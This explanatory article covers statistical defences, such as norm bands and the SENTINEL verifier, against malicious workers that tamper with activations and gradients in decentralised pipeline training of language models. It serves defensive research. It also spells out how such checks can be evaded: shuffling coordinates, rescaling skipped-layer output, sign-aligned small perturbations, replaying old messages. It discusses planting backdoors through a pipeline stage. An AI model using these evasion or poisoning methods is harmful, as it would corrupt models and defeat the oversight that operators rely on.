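# Statistical checks on the activations and gradients passed between pipeline stages

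## What does a receiving stage see, and why can it not simply verify it?

A large language model is a stack of many layers, each holding millions of numerical weights, and training adjusts those weights until the model predicts text well. Companies usually train in a datacentre, where one operator owns every processor and fast cables connect them. Decentralised training uses strangers' machines, which exchange data over the ordinary internet. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes one such run, in which Pluralis Research trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights, between May and June 2026. Pluralis used its own machines and 330 contributed ones, most of them with consumer graphics cards (GPUs).

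A home GPU cannot hold a model of that size while training it. In pipeline parallelism, the operator therefore splits the model into consecutive groups of layers, called stages, and gives each participant one stage to compute. A participant's machine (a worker) takes an array of numbers from the stage before it, runs its own layers on it and passes the result on. Whoever controls the machine can alter that result. The next worker has neither the weights nor the spare time to redo the calculation, so it can only check whether the numbers look like the ones honest workers usually send, which is a much weaker test.

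### One batch through four stages

Take a model of sixteen layers, cut into four stages of four layers each, and follow one batch of text through it.

1. Stage 1 converts the text into numbers, runs its four layers and sends the output to stage 2. This output is the activation. It has one row for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the row encodes what the model has computed about that token so far.
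2. Stage 2 runs its layers on that activation and sends a new one to stage 3, which does the same for stage 4.
3. Stage 4 finishes the calculation, predicts each next token and compares the predictions with the real text. The size of the error is the loss.
4. Stage 4 then computes how the loss would change if each number in the activation it received were slightly larger. This array, the activation gradient, has the same shape as the activation, and it goes back to stage 3.
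5. Stage 3 uses the activation gradient to work out how its own weights should change. It also computes the matching array for its own input and sends that back to stage 2, which repeats the procedure for stage 1.

One worker per stage would be slow and fragile, so several workers usually hold copies of the same stage, called replicas, and process different text. Each replica adjusts its weights on the text it receives, so the replicas drift apart. From time to time, they average their weights to bring them back together. In Pluralis-8B, the replicas averaged 5% of their weights every 20 training steps, so each weight was averaged once every 400 steps.

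The notation comes from Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, a paper that proposes a statistical check for this setting. Worker $(s,r)$ is replica $r$ of stage $s$. Its activation is

$$h^{(s,r)} = f_s(h^{(s-1,r)};\, \theta^{(s)}),$$

where $f_s$ stands for the stage's layers and $\theta^{(s)}$ for their weights. The activation gradient it sends back is

$$g^{(s,r)} = \nabla_{h^{(s-1,r)}} \mathcal{L},$$

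where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. The indices are easy to trip over. $h^{(2,r)}$ describes the output of stage 2, but $g^{(2,r)}$ describes its input, because that is what stage 1 needs to know about. The gradient belonging to $h^{(2,r)}$ is $g^{(3,r)}$, and stage 3 sends it.

Stage 2 sends stage 3 its activations. In Pluralis-8B, the full activation for one passage of 4,096 tokens is an array of 4,096 by 5,120, or about 21 million numbers. That comes to 671 megabits, which would take several seconds to send over a 200-megabit-per-second home connection. Avraham and colleagues build the model so that its activations always lie in a small subspace, and send only the coordinates within that subspace, about a hundredth of the volume. This does not help the receiver spot tampering, because any set of coordinates, including a made-up one, decodes to a point in the subspace. Stage 3 also cannot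 compute the correct activation itself, because it lacks both stage 2's weights and the activation that stage 2 started from.

Stage 2 also lacks the information to check the gradient $g^{(3,r)}$ that comes back to it. Its worker knows which activation it sent out, but it has neither the later layers nor the text that stage 4 scored the predictions against.

### Why voting does not carry over

There is a large literature on tolerating dishonest participants in distributed training. Nearly all of it assumes data parallelism, where every worker holds the whole model, processes its own share of the text and submits a weight gradient, which is a proposed change to the weights. The gradients differ because the texts differ, but they all estimate how the same shared weights should change. The system can therefore replace the usual average with a median, or with a rule such as Krum that picks the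 submission closest to its neighbours, so that a minority of dishonest workers cannot shift the result very far.

Suppose that replica 1 of stage 2 has processed a recipe and replica 2 a court ruling. Their activations represent different texts, so averaging them would not give a better estimate of either. Stage 3 could not use the average, because stage 4 will score the predictions against the next words of the recipe. Voting fails for the same reason. If one array looks unlike the others, the sender may have tampered with it, or the recipe may just be unusual text.

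Lu, Dai and colleagues (2024) stated this problem in *Position*, under the heading "lack of comparable values". They had an even more limited setting in mind, because they expected that most people who start a training run could afford only one pipeline, with no replicas. They add that activations vary more with the data than gradients do, which makes averages a poor guide. They also say that messages cross every stage boundary in every iteration, so a defence has to work at each crossing and not once per round.

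Lu and colleagues give the example of a malicious stage that sends an array of all zeros. The honest stage after it has no correct output to compare the array with, so it computes on the zeros and passes the damage along. The example is a little weak because a one-line rule would reject an all-zero array, and Lu and colleagues concede that real tampering would be much harder to see. But the same problem applies to subtler tampering, since a stage that can reject zeros still has no way to determine what the malicious stage should have sent.

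Replicas help somewhat. Two activations from different texts will not match number for number, but if the same layers produced both, they may well have a similar overall size and spread of values. Statistical checks rely on this weaker comparison, which describes what a stage's messages are generally like but cannot establish that any one message is correct.

### Doing the work twice

Lu and colleagues restore the exact comparison by giving each stage a copy of the previous stage's layers in addition to its own. For example, stage 2 sends both its input and its output to stage 3, which runs its copy of stage 2's layers on that input and checks that the result equals the output.

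A careful attacker can get around this by inventing an input, computing its output correctly and sending the matching pair. To prevent this, stage 1 also sends its activation directly to stage 3, which can then confirm that stage 2 used the right input. An error report still doesn't show which stage is at fault, because stage 3 might be malicious and report errors that never happened. Lu and colleagues therefore route all messages through a trusted central server, so that only the accused stage or its accuser can be at fault. The server then skips both for that batch, and training continues.

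Lu and colleagues tested the framework by fine-tuning existing language models on pipelines of six machines, with one malicious stage that flipped the signs of its activations or replaced gradients with random noise. For the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on web text, with no defence, sign flipping at the higher of two attack rates raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower is better) from 53 to 3,226. At the lower rate the results were mixed, and on several datasets the attacked model had a better perplexity than the clean one, which Lu and colleagues suspect had overfitted. This makes the clean baseline unreliable for judging small effects, though not for judging a sixtyfold increase. They infer their scheme's 100% detection rate by logic rather than measuring it. If every calculation is done twice and untampered copies agree exactly, any tampering shows up as a mismatch.

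Repeating all the work should roughly halve throughput. Dolatabadi and colleagues consider a network of 320 workers in which 160 train the model and the other 160 repeat their work. They put its throughput at 6,483 tokens per second, against 12,966 for the same network with their own statistical check. The first figure is exactly half the second, and they introduce the comparison with the word "conceptually", so they appear to have calculated it rather than timed Lu and colleagues' software. The calculation seems fair, but it leaves out memory, which may be a bigger problem. A worker that also stores its neighbour's layers has to hold twice as much of the model, and the model was split because the workers have little memory.

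Exact duplication is also poorly suited to how current systems train. Different GPU models can round the same calculation differently, so the comparison has to allow some tolerance. And because the replicas' weights in Agora drift apart between averagings, two honest workers of the same stage will give different outputs for the same input. For reasons unrelated to security, Avraham and colleagues had to send each backward pass to the worker that had done the forward pass, since a different replica would have produced a slightly wrong gradient. Anyone recomputing a worker's step would need the weights that worker had at that moment.

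### Checks that leave the work alone

A check avoids redundant computation if nobody runs the sender's layers a second time. The checker may use the message, earlier messages from the same stage, messages from other replicas, and any statistics of these that take little compute. *SENTINEL*'s check, for instance, compares each message with a running average of past ones. Spot checks fall outside this definition because they repeat some of the computation, though only for a small random sample of steps.

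Checking an activation against stored averages takes far less computation than recomputing it. Avraham and colleagues put one full-size layer block of the Pluralis-8B architecture at about 310 million weights, and a middle stage had four blocks. At the usual two arithmetic operations per weight per token, redoing the forward pass of such a stage would take roughly half a million operations for each number in the uncompressed activation. Comparing that number with a stored average takes a handful, so an ordinary processor without a GPU can keep up.

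Inspecting a participant's software is a different kind of safeguard. Node-0, Agora's predecessor, verified that joining machines ran the official code, which Snewin, in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, calls a weak form of verification. Agora's admission service does the same check. It examines the program when a machine joins, but not the numbers the machine sends for the next three weeks.

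### Where the check can sit

The receiving worker already has the message and could check it, but has very little to compare it with. In a fixed grid, replica 5 of stage 3 receives activations only from replica 5 of stage 2, so if that sender had cheated from the start, the receiver would take its corrupted activations as normal. The receiver may also be the attacker, in which case its accusations can't be trusted.

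Dolatabadi and colleagues put the check in a verifier, a trusted machine between two stages through which all messages pass. A verifier receives the output of every replica, so it can estimate what is normal from the whole group. This helps as long as fewer than half of the replicas are malicious, which they assume. The verifier can also stop a bad activation before later stages compute on it. They further assume that the first and last stages are honest, because those stages handle the data and the loss. Pluralis-8B met that condition, since the company ran those two stages itself and admitted contributors only to the ones in between.

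The cost of a verifier depends on how messages travel between stages. In SWARM, a 2023 framework for pipeline training on unreliable machines, coordinating machines called trainers collect each activation and relay it to an available worker in the next stage, so workers never contact that stage themselves. Because trainers already handle the messages a verifier would check, Dolatabadi and colleagues propose adding the check there. They assume that the operator runs the trainers, at an estimated $0.15 per hour each on Amazon's cloud, against $1.21 for a GPU worker. A large run needs many trainers, however, so each one handles only some of the messages. The 32 trainers in their SWARM experiment each kept their own running averages and synchronised them only once.

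Pluralis-8B still worked this way, with about 745 trainers relaying every activation. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* describes a later run, Pluralis-13B in September 2026, that tested direct routing between workers in place of the central trainers. According to Pluralis' *Training Architecture*, each worker now picks a worker in the next stage and sends its activation directly to it, and the gradients return along the same route. A central service still keeps the list of participants, but no batch passes through it.

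This removes the obvious place to run a verifier. An operator could put relays back, which would add a hop, or leave the check to the receiving workers. Each receiver would at least get messages from more than one sender, because routing follows the current load. With fifteen workers per stage, about the Pluralis-8B figure, and evenly spread traffic, it would get around a fifteenth of any one sender's messages. The operator's own workers could serve as trusted receivers (Pluralis ran four in each middle stage of the 8B run), but they too could inspect only the messages routed to them. Pluralis' *Overview* of Agora lists defence against adversarial peers as future work, "not yet implemented".

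### What the attacker may want

How good a check has to be depends on the attacker. An attacker who wants to slow training or make it fail usually has to make large or frequent changes to the messages, which tend to be visible. Dolatabadi and colleagues concentrate on this case.

A free-rider wants the reward for taking part, whether money, reputation or access to the model, without doing the computation. Snewin gives the example of a worker that sends random gradients because they take less computation to produce than correct ones. The free-rider does not care whether this harms the model and only needs to pass the check, so any way of producing normal-looking numbers with little computation will do.

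A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Lu and colleagues argue that a malicious stage could plant one, citing earlier studies that inserted backdoors without access to the original training data, but their own experiments tested only disruptive attacks. The attacker needs the rest of the training to go well, because nobody would deploy a broken model, so the loss on ordinary text should not change. A healthy loss curve is the usual evidence that a defence against disruption has worked, but it is not evidence that the model has no backdoor.

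## What do limits on the size of activations catch?

The checks that need the least computation test whether a message has the right form and whether its numbers are about as large as usual. The receiver can first reject any array that doesn't have the expected number of rows and columns. It can then look for infinity, which computers store when a number overflows, and NaN ("not a number"), which they store when an operation is undefined. One NaN spreads quickly, because any sum that includes it is also NaN.

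Two further checks concern size. Each token's row is a list of $d$ coordinates, $h = (h_1, \dots, h_d)$, and its norm is its length:

$$\lVert h \rVert = \sqrt{h_1^2 + h_2^2 + \dots + h_d^2}.$$

A norm band sets a lower and an upper limit on this length. Coordinate bands set a separate pair of limits for each of the $d$ values.

### Setting a band

The checker's limits come from messages presumed honest. Suppose it records the norms of tokens at one stage boundary during a trusted warm-up. A quarter of the norms lie below 31.5, half below 32 and three quarters below 32.5, so the middle half spans 1. A common rule allows 1.5 times that span on either side of the median, which gives a band from 30.5 to 33.5. Dolatabadi and colleagues apply this rule to distances from a reference average instead of to norms, and adjust the factor of 1.5 to hold the false positive rate at a chosen level.

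As training goes on, the checker adds newly accepted values and drops the oldest, so the band shifts as the activations change. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which describes a fault detector run on ByteDance's training clusters, notes that activation magnitudes do not change rapidly during training. A moving band should therefore keep up.

Computing a norm takes one multiplication and one addition per number, or about 42 million operations for the full Pluralis-8B activation, a tiny fraction of what recomputing it would take. Coordinate bands need two comparisons per number and two stored limits per coordinate, or 10,240 limits for Pluralis-8B.

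### A few coordinates make up most of the norm

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few of a language model's activation values are far larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B the largest was 2,622, while the median size was 0.2. They count a value as a massive activation if it exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B these values always occur in the same two coordinates, and only on the first token and the first full stop or line break. The sizes they list imply that four values out of about 40,000 account for more than 95% of the sum of squares.

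Take a token with 1,024 coordinates, one of size 500 and the rest of size 1. Its norm is

$$\sqrt{500^2 + 1023} \approx 501.$$

If the sender sets the other 1,023 coordinates to zero, the norm falls to 500, a change of 0.2%. A check that allows the norm to vary by 1% in either direction accepts the result, although the sender has erased all but one of the token's values. These sizes are realistic, since *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports massive activations of about 400 in Llama-3.2-1B, which has 2,048 coordinates.

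The example overstates the harm somewhat, because transformer layers divide each token by its norm before they use it, so small values next to a value of 500 nearly vanish anyway. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that this normalization turns tokens with such massive values into almost constant inputs through the middle layers. The late layers then cancel the massive values, after which the erased small values could matter again.

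Massive activations cause a worse problem by loosening the limits on ordinary tokens. A token whose 1,024 coordinates all have size 1 has a norm of 32. If the checker uses one band for all tokens, that band must include both 32 and 501, so a sender could enlarge an ordinary token fifteenfold and still pass. Separate bands would solve this where only the first token is affected, as in LLaMA2-13B. But in Mixtral-8x7B, massive activations also appear on punctuation and on words such as "and" and "of", so the checker would have to know the text or guess the kind of token from the array it is checking.

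Activations from honest workers can even fail the test for infinities. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that Gemma-3's activations exceeded the range of the 16-bit format float16, which ends at about 65,500, and became infinite. A network that sends its messages in float16 could therefore flag honest workers. The bfloat16 format, which is common in training, has a far larger range. Designers can also change how a model normalises its activations, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues found suppressed massive activations with no loss in language-modelling performance.

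### Norms grow with depth

In most current transformers, each layer adds its output to a running total, and this total is what one stage sends to the next. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a short derivation of what happens to its length. If $L$ layers each add an independent random vector $h_l$ of length 1, with no preferred direction, the cross terms average to zero and

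$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\lVert \sum_{l=1}^{L} h_l \Big\rVert^2 = L,$$

so the norm is about $\sqrt{L}$. Growth is faster if layers reinforce what is already in the total, which *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) describes as natural, since each layer takes that total as its input.

Each stage boundary therefore needs its own band. In the sixteen-layer model with four stages, the norms at the three boundaries would be about 2, 2.8 and 3.5.

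This growth helps the checker detect the simplest form of free-riding. If the worker at stage 3 skips its four layers and forwards the activation it received, the norm will be 2.8 instead of 3.5, about 18% too low, and a reasonable band will catch the difference. But the worker can pass by multiplying everything by 1.22, which takes almost no compute. The gap is also smaller in deep models, where four missing layers out of sixty lower the norm by only 3%. Some new designs remove the gap. The model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) divides the running total by $\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ contributions, which on the same assumptions keeps the norm constant at every depth, so skipping layers would not change it.

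### What coordinate bands repair

A coordinate band catches a single value that leaves that coordinate's usual range. If the sender in the example raises one small coordinate from 1 to 20, the norm rises by less than 0.1%, but the coordinate is far outside its band.

The bands also protect the massive activations, whose honest values vary little. Over 100 passages, the largest one in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations to zero at one layer of that model, its average accuracy on five tests fell from 69% to 37%. Zeroing the same number of median-sized values had no effect. The bands must differ between tokens here too, because the same coordinate is small on most of them.

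Coordinate bands catch the erasure of the other 1,023 values if each value always has size 1, because zero is then out of range. In real models, however, ordinary coordinates regularly pass through zero. At a median-sized position in LLaMA2-7B, the mean was 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.3, so a band of three standard deviations runs from −0.7 to 1.1 and includes zero. Each erased value therefore passes its own check. It is abnormal for all of them to be zero at once, but a check that takes coordinates one at a time cannot detect that.

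### Five simple corruptions

The table applies both kinds of band to some simple ways of corrupting a message.

| Corruption | Norm band | Coordinate bands |
|---|---|---|
| All values set to zero | Catches it | Catch it only at coordinates that normally stay away from zero |
| All values multiplied by the same factor | Catches it if the factor is outside the band's tolerance | Catch it mainly at massive activations |
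| All signs reversed | Misses it: the norm is exactly the same | Catch it at coordinates that normally keep one sign |
| Coordinates reordered | Misses it: the norm is exactly the same | Catch it if a massive activation moves |
| Old message sent again | Misses it, unless norms have since drifted | Miss it, with the same exception |

The norm is computed from squared values, so flipping their signs or reordering them doesn't change it. This is a serious gap, because sign flipping is the attack that wrecked GPT-2's training in experiments by Lu and colleagues. Coordinate bands help only against careless attackers, since an attacker who leaves the massive activations alone and shuffles the rest will mostly stay inside the bands.

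A free-rider can do even less work by drawing 1,024 random numbers and rescaling them to a norm of 32. Fixing the norm removes only one of the 1,024 degrees of freedom.

### Evidence from faulty hardware

Researchers have tested size limits more thoroughly against broken processors. Sometimes a chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Google's estimate of one such event every week or two during Gemini's training.

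The size of an error depends on which bit is wrong. A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its scale and a mantissa that holds its digits. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a flipped exponent bit turns 3.141 into 3,248, while a flip in the mantissa reduces precision only slightly. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped bits one position at a time while training a small model, and only flips in exponent bits measurably affected its loss.

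The shape and finiteness checks catch some real faults. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters and found that mismatched shapes and NaN values were among the first signs of trouble. But most faults give no such sign. Lei and colleagues confirmed 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours, and only three showed up as visible failures such as a NaN loss. They found the others mostly by comparing results that the training software already computes twice.

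Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe the closest published method to a norm band in *TrainSDC*. They trained two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, on six GPUs that each held the whole model. At four layers, their guard measures how much the typical size of the activation changes when the layer adds its output. It compares each GPU's change with the median of the other five, and sets the limit at 2.5 times the largest deviation in honest steps, using both a calibration period and the latest 64 steps. Measuring the change in size removes most of the difficulty with depth. The guard adds very little computation, because the model already computes these sizes when it normalises.

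Xia and colleagues then flipped four random bits in each of 10 or 100,000 numbers and tried 48 faults of each size on each model. On the Llama model, the guard caught 17 of the small faults and 41 of the large ones. On the Qwen model, it caught 7 and 32. It raised no false alarms in 200 honest steps per model. When they lowered the limit to the largest honest deviation, the guard caught all 96 faults on the Llama model but raised an alarm in 16.5% of honest steps. On the Qwen model, the lower limit caused false alarms in 8.5% of steps and caught no additional faults.

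A plain test for infinities and NaN did much worse in the full training runs. With 10 corrupted numbers per fault, the Llama model's perplexity rose by 4.04, the same as with no protection. With 100,000, the test kept the run from breaking down, but perplexity still rose by 28.6.

Random errors in the queries and keys, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, barely changed the size of later activations. But they caused the largest lasting increase in loss of any forward-pass fault. Xia and colleagues concluded that monitoring magnitudes could miss these errors, and had the GPUs do that part of the computation twice.

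Small errors can also add up. Ma and colleagues tested fifteen defective machines and found that the error in the weight gradient never exceeded about 5% of the gradient's norm. The pretraining loss looked normal, but the weights drifted towards a different solution than healthy machines reached. Zheng and colleagues deliberately changed 10% of tensor values by 10%, and the loss at first differed by less than 5%. Even if every change made a value larger, the norm would rise by only about 1%.

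The best result for a size check comes from faults in the backward pass, where errors tend to be huge. When Altenbernd and colleagues injected faults there, the norm of the weight gradient rose from about 2 to between 100 and $10^{19}$ in the affected runs. Their detector looks for sudden jumps in the size of the weight update, and becomes more sensitive when the gradient norm also jumps. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, the faults raised the final loss from 3.26 to 3.34, and recomputing each flagged step brought it back to 3.26. Detection added about 1% to the running time and produced no false alarms in clean runs.

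They also found a good reason to keep the finiteness check. Training software usually scales down any gradient whose norm is too large. If the norm is infinite, the scaling factor is zero, so a single bad value can wipe out the whole step's gradient. When several replicas pool their gradients, they would all lose that step's work.

### Why an attacker is harder to catch than a faulty chip

A random bit flip usually either does very little or produces an extremely large number, so a check that removes extremely large numbers prevents much of the harm. This probably explains why Xia and colleagues' models ended up almost identical to ones trained without faults, even though their complete system missed more than half of the 10-number faults in the forward pass. That system also rescales gradients to make bit flips less damaging.

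An attacker can do harm without large values. The ordinary token has 1,024 coordinates of size 1, so its norm is 32. If an attacker changes every coordinate by 0.1, some up and some down, the change has a length of 3.2. If the change is at right angles to the activation, the norm rises to 32.16, or by 0.5%, which is inside a 1% band. Later layers might read some property of the text along one direction, in which all coordinates have equal weight apart from their signs. If the signs of the changes are random, the changes mostly cancel, and the reading typically shifts by about 0.1. An attacker who matches the signs to that direction shifts the reading by 3.2, which is 32 times as far, with practically the same norm.

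The attacker also decides how often to tamper. In one experiment by Altenbernd and colleagues, a fault in one of every thousand steps left the loss at its normal 4.30, because training recovered between faults. The same fault in every step raised the loss to 7.38. Hardware faults severe enough to matter are rare, but a malicious worker may run its stage for weeks and can tamper with every batch.

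Some of the hardware methods also rely on the machine being checked. The guard of Xia and colleagues uses sizes that each GPU computes for itself, so a dishonest worker could report false ones. A receiver can measure only the stage's final output, not the change at each layer. Recomputation has the same weakness. A faulty chip will probably give a different answer the second time, which exposes the error, but a malicious worker can send the same false array again.

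## How can a receiver test whether activations follow the usual distribution?

Size limits don't cover the pattern of values in a message, so a worker can reverse every sign and still pass a norm band. A distribution test compares the whole message with a record of what the stage usually sends. SENTINEL, which Dolatabadi and colleagues published in March 2026, is the main example for pipeline training. Its verifier keeps a running average of past activations, measures each new activation's distance from that average in four ways, and flags the message if any of the four distances is unusual.

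### The reference average

At every step, the verifier averages the activations from the $d_s$ replicas of stage $s$ and mixes the result into the reference average $m^{(s)}$:

$$m_t^{(s)} = \beta\, m_{t-1}^{(s)} + (1-\beta)\,\frac{1}{d_s}\sum_{r=1}^{d_s} h_t^{(s,r)}.$$

The decay rate $\beta$ sets how slowly old messages lose weight in the average. Most of the activation experiments use $\beta = 0.9$, which gives the newest step a weight of 10%, the step before it 9%, and the last 22 steps together about 90%. The verifier stores only one array the size of a message, and the average follows the activations as training changes the model's weights. The average's starting value comes from a warm-up with honest workers only.

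The verifier compares each new message with $m_{t-1}$, the reference from before the message arrived, and excludes flagged messages when updating the reference. If it wrongly accepts a bad message from one of eight replicas, the reference moves by only an eightieth of that message's error. But if a quarter of the replicas keep making the same undetected change, the reference eventually moves by a quarter of that change, whatever $\beta$ is.

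In SWARM, a trainer handles one worker's message at a time, so it updates its reference with that single message rather than an average over replicas, which makes the reference noisier. With $\beta = 0.9$, averaging over eight replicas gives a reference about as steady as the mean of 152 independent messages, compared with 19 for a single trainer. Dolatabadi and colleagues still found similar thresholds across all 32 trainers when they plotted them for one worker.

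### Four deviation scores

Suppose the message and the reference each contain $N$ numbers, $h_i$ and $m_i$. The simplest score is the mean absolute difference:

$$\Omega_{L_1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |h_i - m_i|.$$

The statistic rises when a worker enlarges the values or shifts them all in one direction. Because it averages over the whole array, it hardly responds to a large change to a few entries. Raising one entry in a million by 1,000 adds only 0.001 to the statistic.

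For the normalised Euclidean distance, the verifier first standardises both arrays, subtracting the mean from each and dividing by the standard deviation. It then averages the squared differences:

$$\Omega_{L_2} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (\bar h_i - \bar m_i)^2 = 2(1-\rho).$$

If the standardisation runs over the whole array, the second form follows from expanding the square, where $\rho$ is the correlation between message and reference. The score therefore depends only on the pattern of high and low values, so doubling every value leaves it unchanged, while reordering the coordinates generally changes it. Massive activations could be a problem. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that a handful of entries make up most of the sum of squares in LLaMA2-7B. Such entries would also determine most of $\rho$, so a worker could alter the rest with little effect on the score.

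The sign flip ratio is the share of entries whose sign differs from the reference:

$$\Omega_{SFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[\operatorname{sign}(h_i) \neq \operatorname{sign}(m_i)\big].$$

It ignores magnitudes, so a value of 0.001 counts as much as a value of 500. Where the reference is close to zero, honest entries fall on either side of it almost at random.

The sliced Wasserstein distance treats the message as a cloud of $n$ points, one for each token. The verifier picks a random direction $u$ and computes how far each token lies along it, which turns the cloud into a list of $n$ numbers. It does the same for the reference, sorts both lists and averages the gaps between numbers of equal rank. Repeating this for many directions gives

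$$\Omega_{SW} = \mathbb{E}_u\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big|(hu)_{(j)} - (mu)_{(j)}\big|\right],$$

where the subscript $(j)$ means the $j$-th smallest value. This score responds when the cloud moves or spreads out. Sorting discards the order of the tokens, so a worker could shuffle them without changing it.

### Why honest messages lie far from the average

The reference for the 17th token of a passage combines the activations at the 17th token of more than a hundred unrelated passages. It keeps what these activations have in common but loses what the model computed about each text. Activations from a recipe and a court ruling are both far from the reference, mostly because they contain the information that the next stage needs.

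We can roughly estimate the sizes of the scores with a toy model in which each entry is the sum of a common part, which is the same for all texts and tokens, and a text part. Both parts are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across coordinates for the common part and 1 for the text part. The reference converges to the common part. The table gives the expected scores for an honest message, for the five corruptions from the previous section and for added noise.

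| Message | Mean absolute difference | Normalised Euclidean distance | Sign flip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.80 | 1.11 | 35% |
| All values set to zero | 0.40 | undefined | 100% |
| All values doubled | 1.64 | 1.11 | 35% |
| All signs reversed | 1.13 | 2.89 | 65% |
| Coordinates reordered | 0.98 | 2.00 | 50% |
| Old message sent again | 0.80 | 1.11 | 35% |
| Random noise added, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.89 | 1.18 | 37% |

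In this model, the sliced Wasserstein distance equals the mean absolute difference, because averaging leaves every token of the reference at the same point. Real references keep some spread, but much less than a real message, so the score depends mostly on how spread out the message's tokens are.

The scores clearly separate messages with reversed signs or reordered coordinates from honest ones. An old message scores the same as an honest one until the weights have changed enough to move the common part. The noise in the last row is half as strong as everything the model has computed about the text, yet it raises no score by more than 12%. Honest batches could easily differ by that much. If the text part were 10% larger for computer code than for ordinary prose, an honest batch of code would have a mean absolute difference of 0.88, against 0.89 for the noisy message.

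### Setting the threshold

The verifier therefore needs to know how much honest scores vary. For every stage and every score, it keeps the values of accepted messages from all replicas over the last 100 steps. It finds their quartiles $q_1$ and $q_3$ and their median $q_2$, and flags a new score $\Gamma$ if

$$|\Gamma - q_2| \geq k\,(q_3 - q_1).$$

Suppose the median is 0.40 and the quartiles are 0.38 and 0.42. The interquartile range is 0.04, so with $k = 1.5$ the verifier flags scores of 0.34 or less and 0.46 or more. The lower limit is useful because a message can be suspiciously close to the average. For example, if a free-rider sends a copy of the reference, the message's mean absolute difference is zero.

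Dolatabadi and colleagues take the value 1.5 from the statistician John Tukey, but they measure from the median, while Tukey's fences start from the quartiles. In the example, Tukey's fences would lie at 0.32 and 0.48. The interquartile range of a normal distribution is 1.35 standard deviations, so Tukey's fences lie 2.70 standard deviations from the median, and 0.7% of honest scores fall outside them. Limits measured from the median lie 2.02 standard deviations away, and 4.3% of honest scores fall outside them. With four independent scores, 16% of honest messages would fail at least one. The real scores overlap, so the true share would be lower, but still far too high for a system that checks every message. Setting $k = 2$ would restore Tukey's limits.

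In practice, $k$ does not stay at 1.5. The verifier adjusts it repeatedly:

1. It counts the share of stored scores that lie outside the current limits.
2. If the share is above a target, it multiplies $k$ by a growth factor, usually 1.1 for activations, and counts again, up to ten times.
3. If the share is far below the target, it shrinks $k$ in the same way, usually by a factor of 0.9.
4. It moves the limits outwards if they are closer to the median than a set fraction of the median.

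For the main test model, which has 0.6 billion weights and eight replicas per stage, the target share of activation scores outside the limits is 0.01%. The verifier can't hit this target because the window holds at most 800 scores, so even one outside the limits is at least 0.125%. It widens the limits until they include every stored score or it runs out of rounds, and it stops narrowing them once a score falls outside again. The limits therefore end up near the most extreme score the verifier has recently accepted.

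The count also leaves out false alarms, because the window contains only accepted messages. The real false positive rate can therefore be well above the target while the measured rate looks acceptable.

The minimum distance in the last step keeps the limits from becoming too tight after a period when the scores vary little. For the same model, it is 15% of the median. If the quartiles in the example moved to 0.39 and 0.41, $k = 1.5$ would put the limits at 0.37 and 0.43, and the minimum distance would widen them to 0.34 and 0.46. However, the minimum distance alone also guarantees that the noisy message in the toy model passes, because all of that message's scores are within 15% of the honest values.

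Dolatabadi and colleagues tuned these settings in preliminary runs for each configuration. The minimum distance for activations ranges from 15% to 35%, and the 1.2-billion-parameter model uses $\beta = 0.99$. An operator with a new architecture would have to repeat some of this tuning, although the settings for the 0.6-billion-parameter model also worked on two models of a different design.

### How much each part contributes

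Dolatabadi and colleagues tested whether the verifier needs all four scores by training the 0.6-billion-parameter model with the verifier using one score at a time. Three of the eight workers at each attacked stage were malicious and used a random mixture of attacks on activations and gradients. The validation loss without an attack was 3.821.

| Score used | Precision | Recall | F1 | Validation loss |
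|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign flip ratio | 42.9% | 83.3% | 56.6 | 8.882 |
| Sliced Wasserstein distance | 40.0% | 94.4% | 56.2 | 6.332 |
| Normalised Euclidean distance | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0 | 10.274 |
| Mean absolute difference | 71.1% | 88.9% | 79.0 | 3.883 |
| All four | 83.7% | 92.3% | 87.8 | 3.831 |

Used alone, the mean absolute difference kept the loss within about 0.06 of the clean run, while training failed with each of the other scores. F1 is a poor guide to damage here. The normalised Euclidean distance had the second-best F1 of the single scores but the worst loss, probably because it missed a few very harmful attackers. For example, doubling every value does not change this distance.

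Precision is highest with all four scores, even though a message that fails any one of them counts as suspicious, so more tests should mean more false alarms. This is probably because a missed attacker corrupts the reference average and the stages that follow, which makes honest workers look abnormal. Judging by the recall figures, the single-score runs probably had 36 attackers and the combined run 39, so the comparison is not perfectly matched, but the differences in loss are too large for that to matter much.

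Another experiment removed the running average by setting $\beta = 0$, which reduces the reference to the average of a single step. The attackers sent activations from 100 steps earlier. The verifier still caught every attacker, but precision fell to 23%, so it banned about ten honest workers for every three attackers. The loss rose to 6.248, against 3.826 with the normal settings. An average of eight messages still contains much text-specific variation, and one bad message shifts it by an eighth of that message's error. The exact amount of smoothing mattered much less, with precision at 94.7% for $\beta = 0.6$ and 90.0% for $\beta = 0.99$.

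### Other tests for unusual activations

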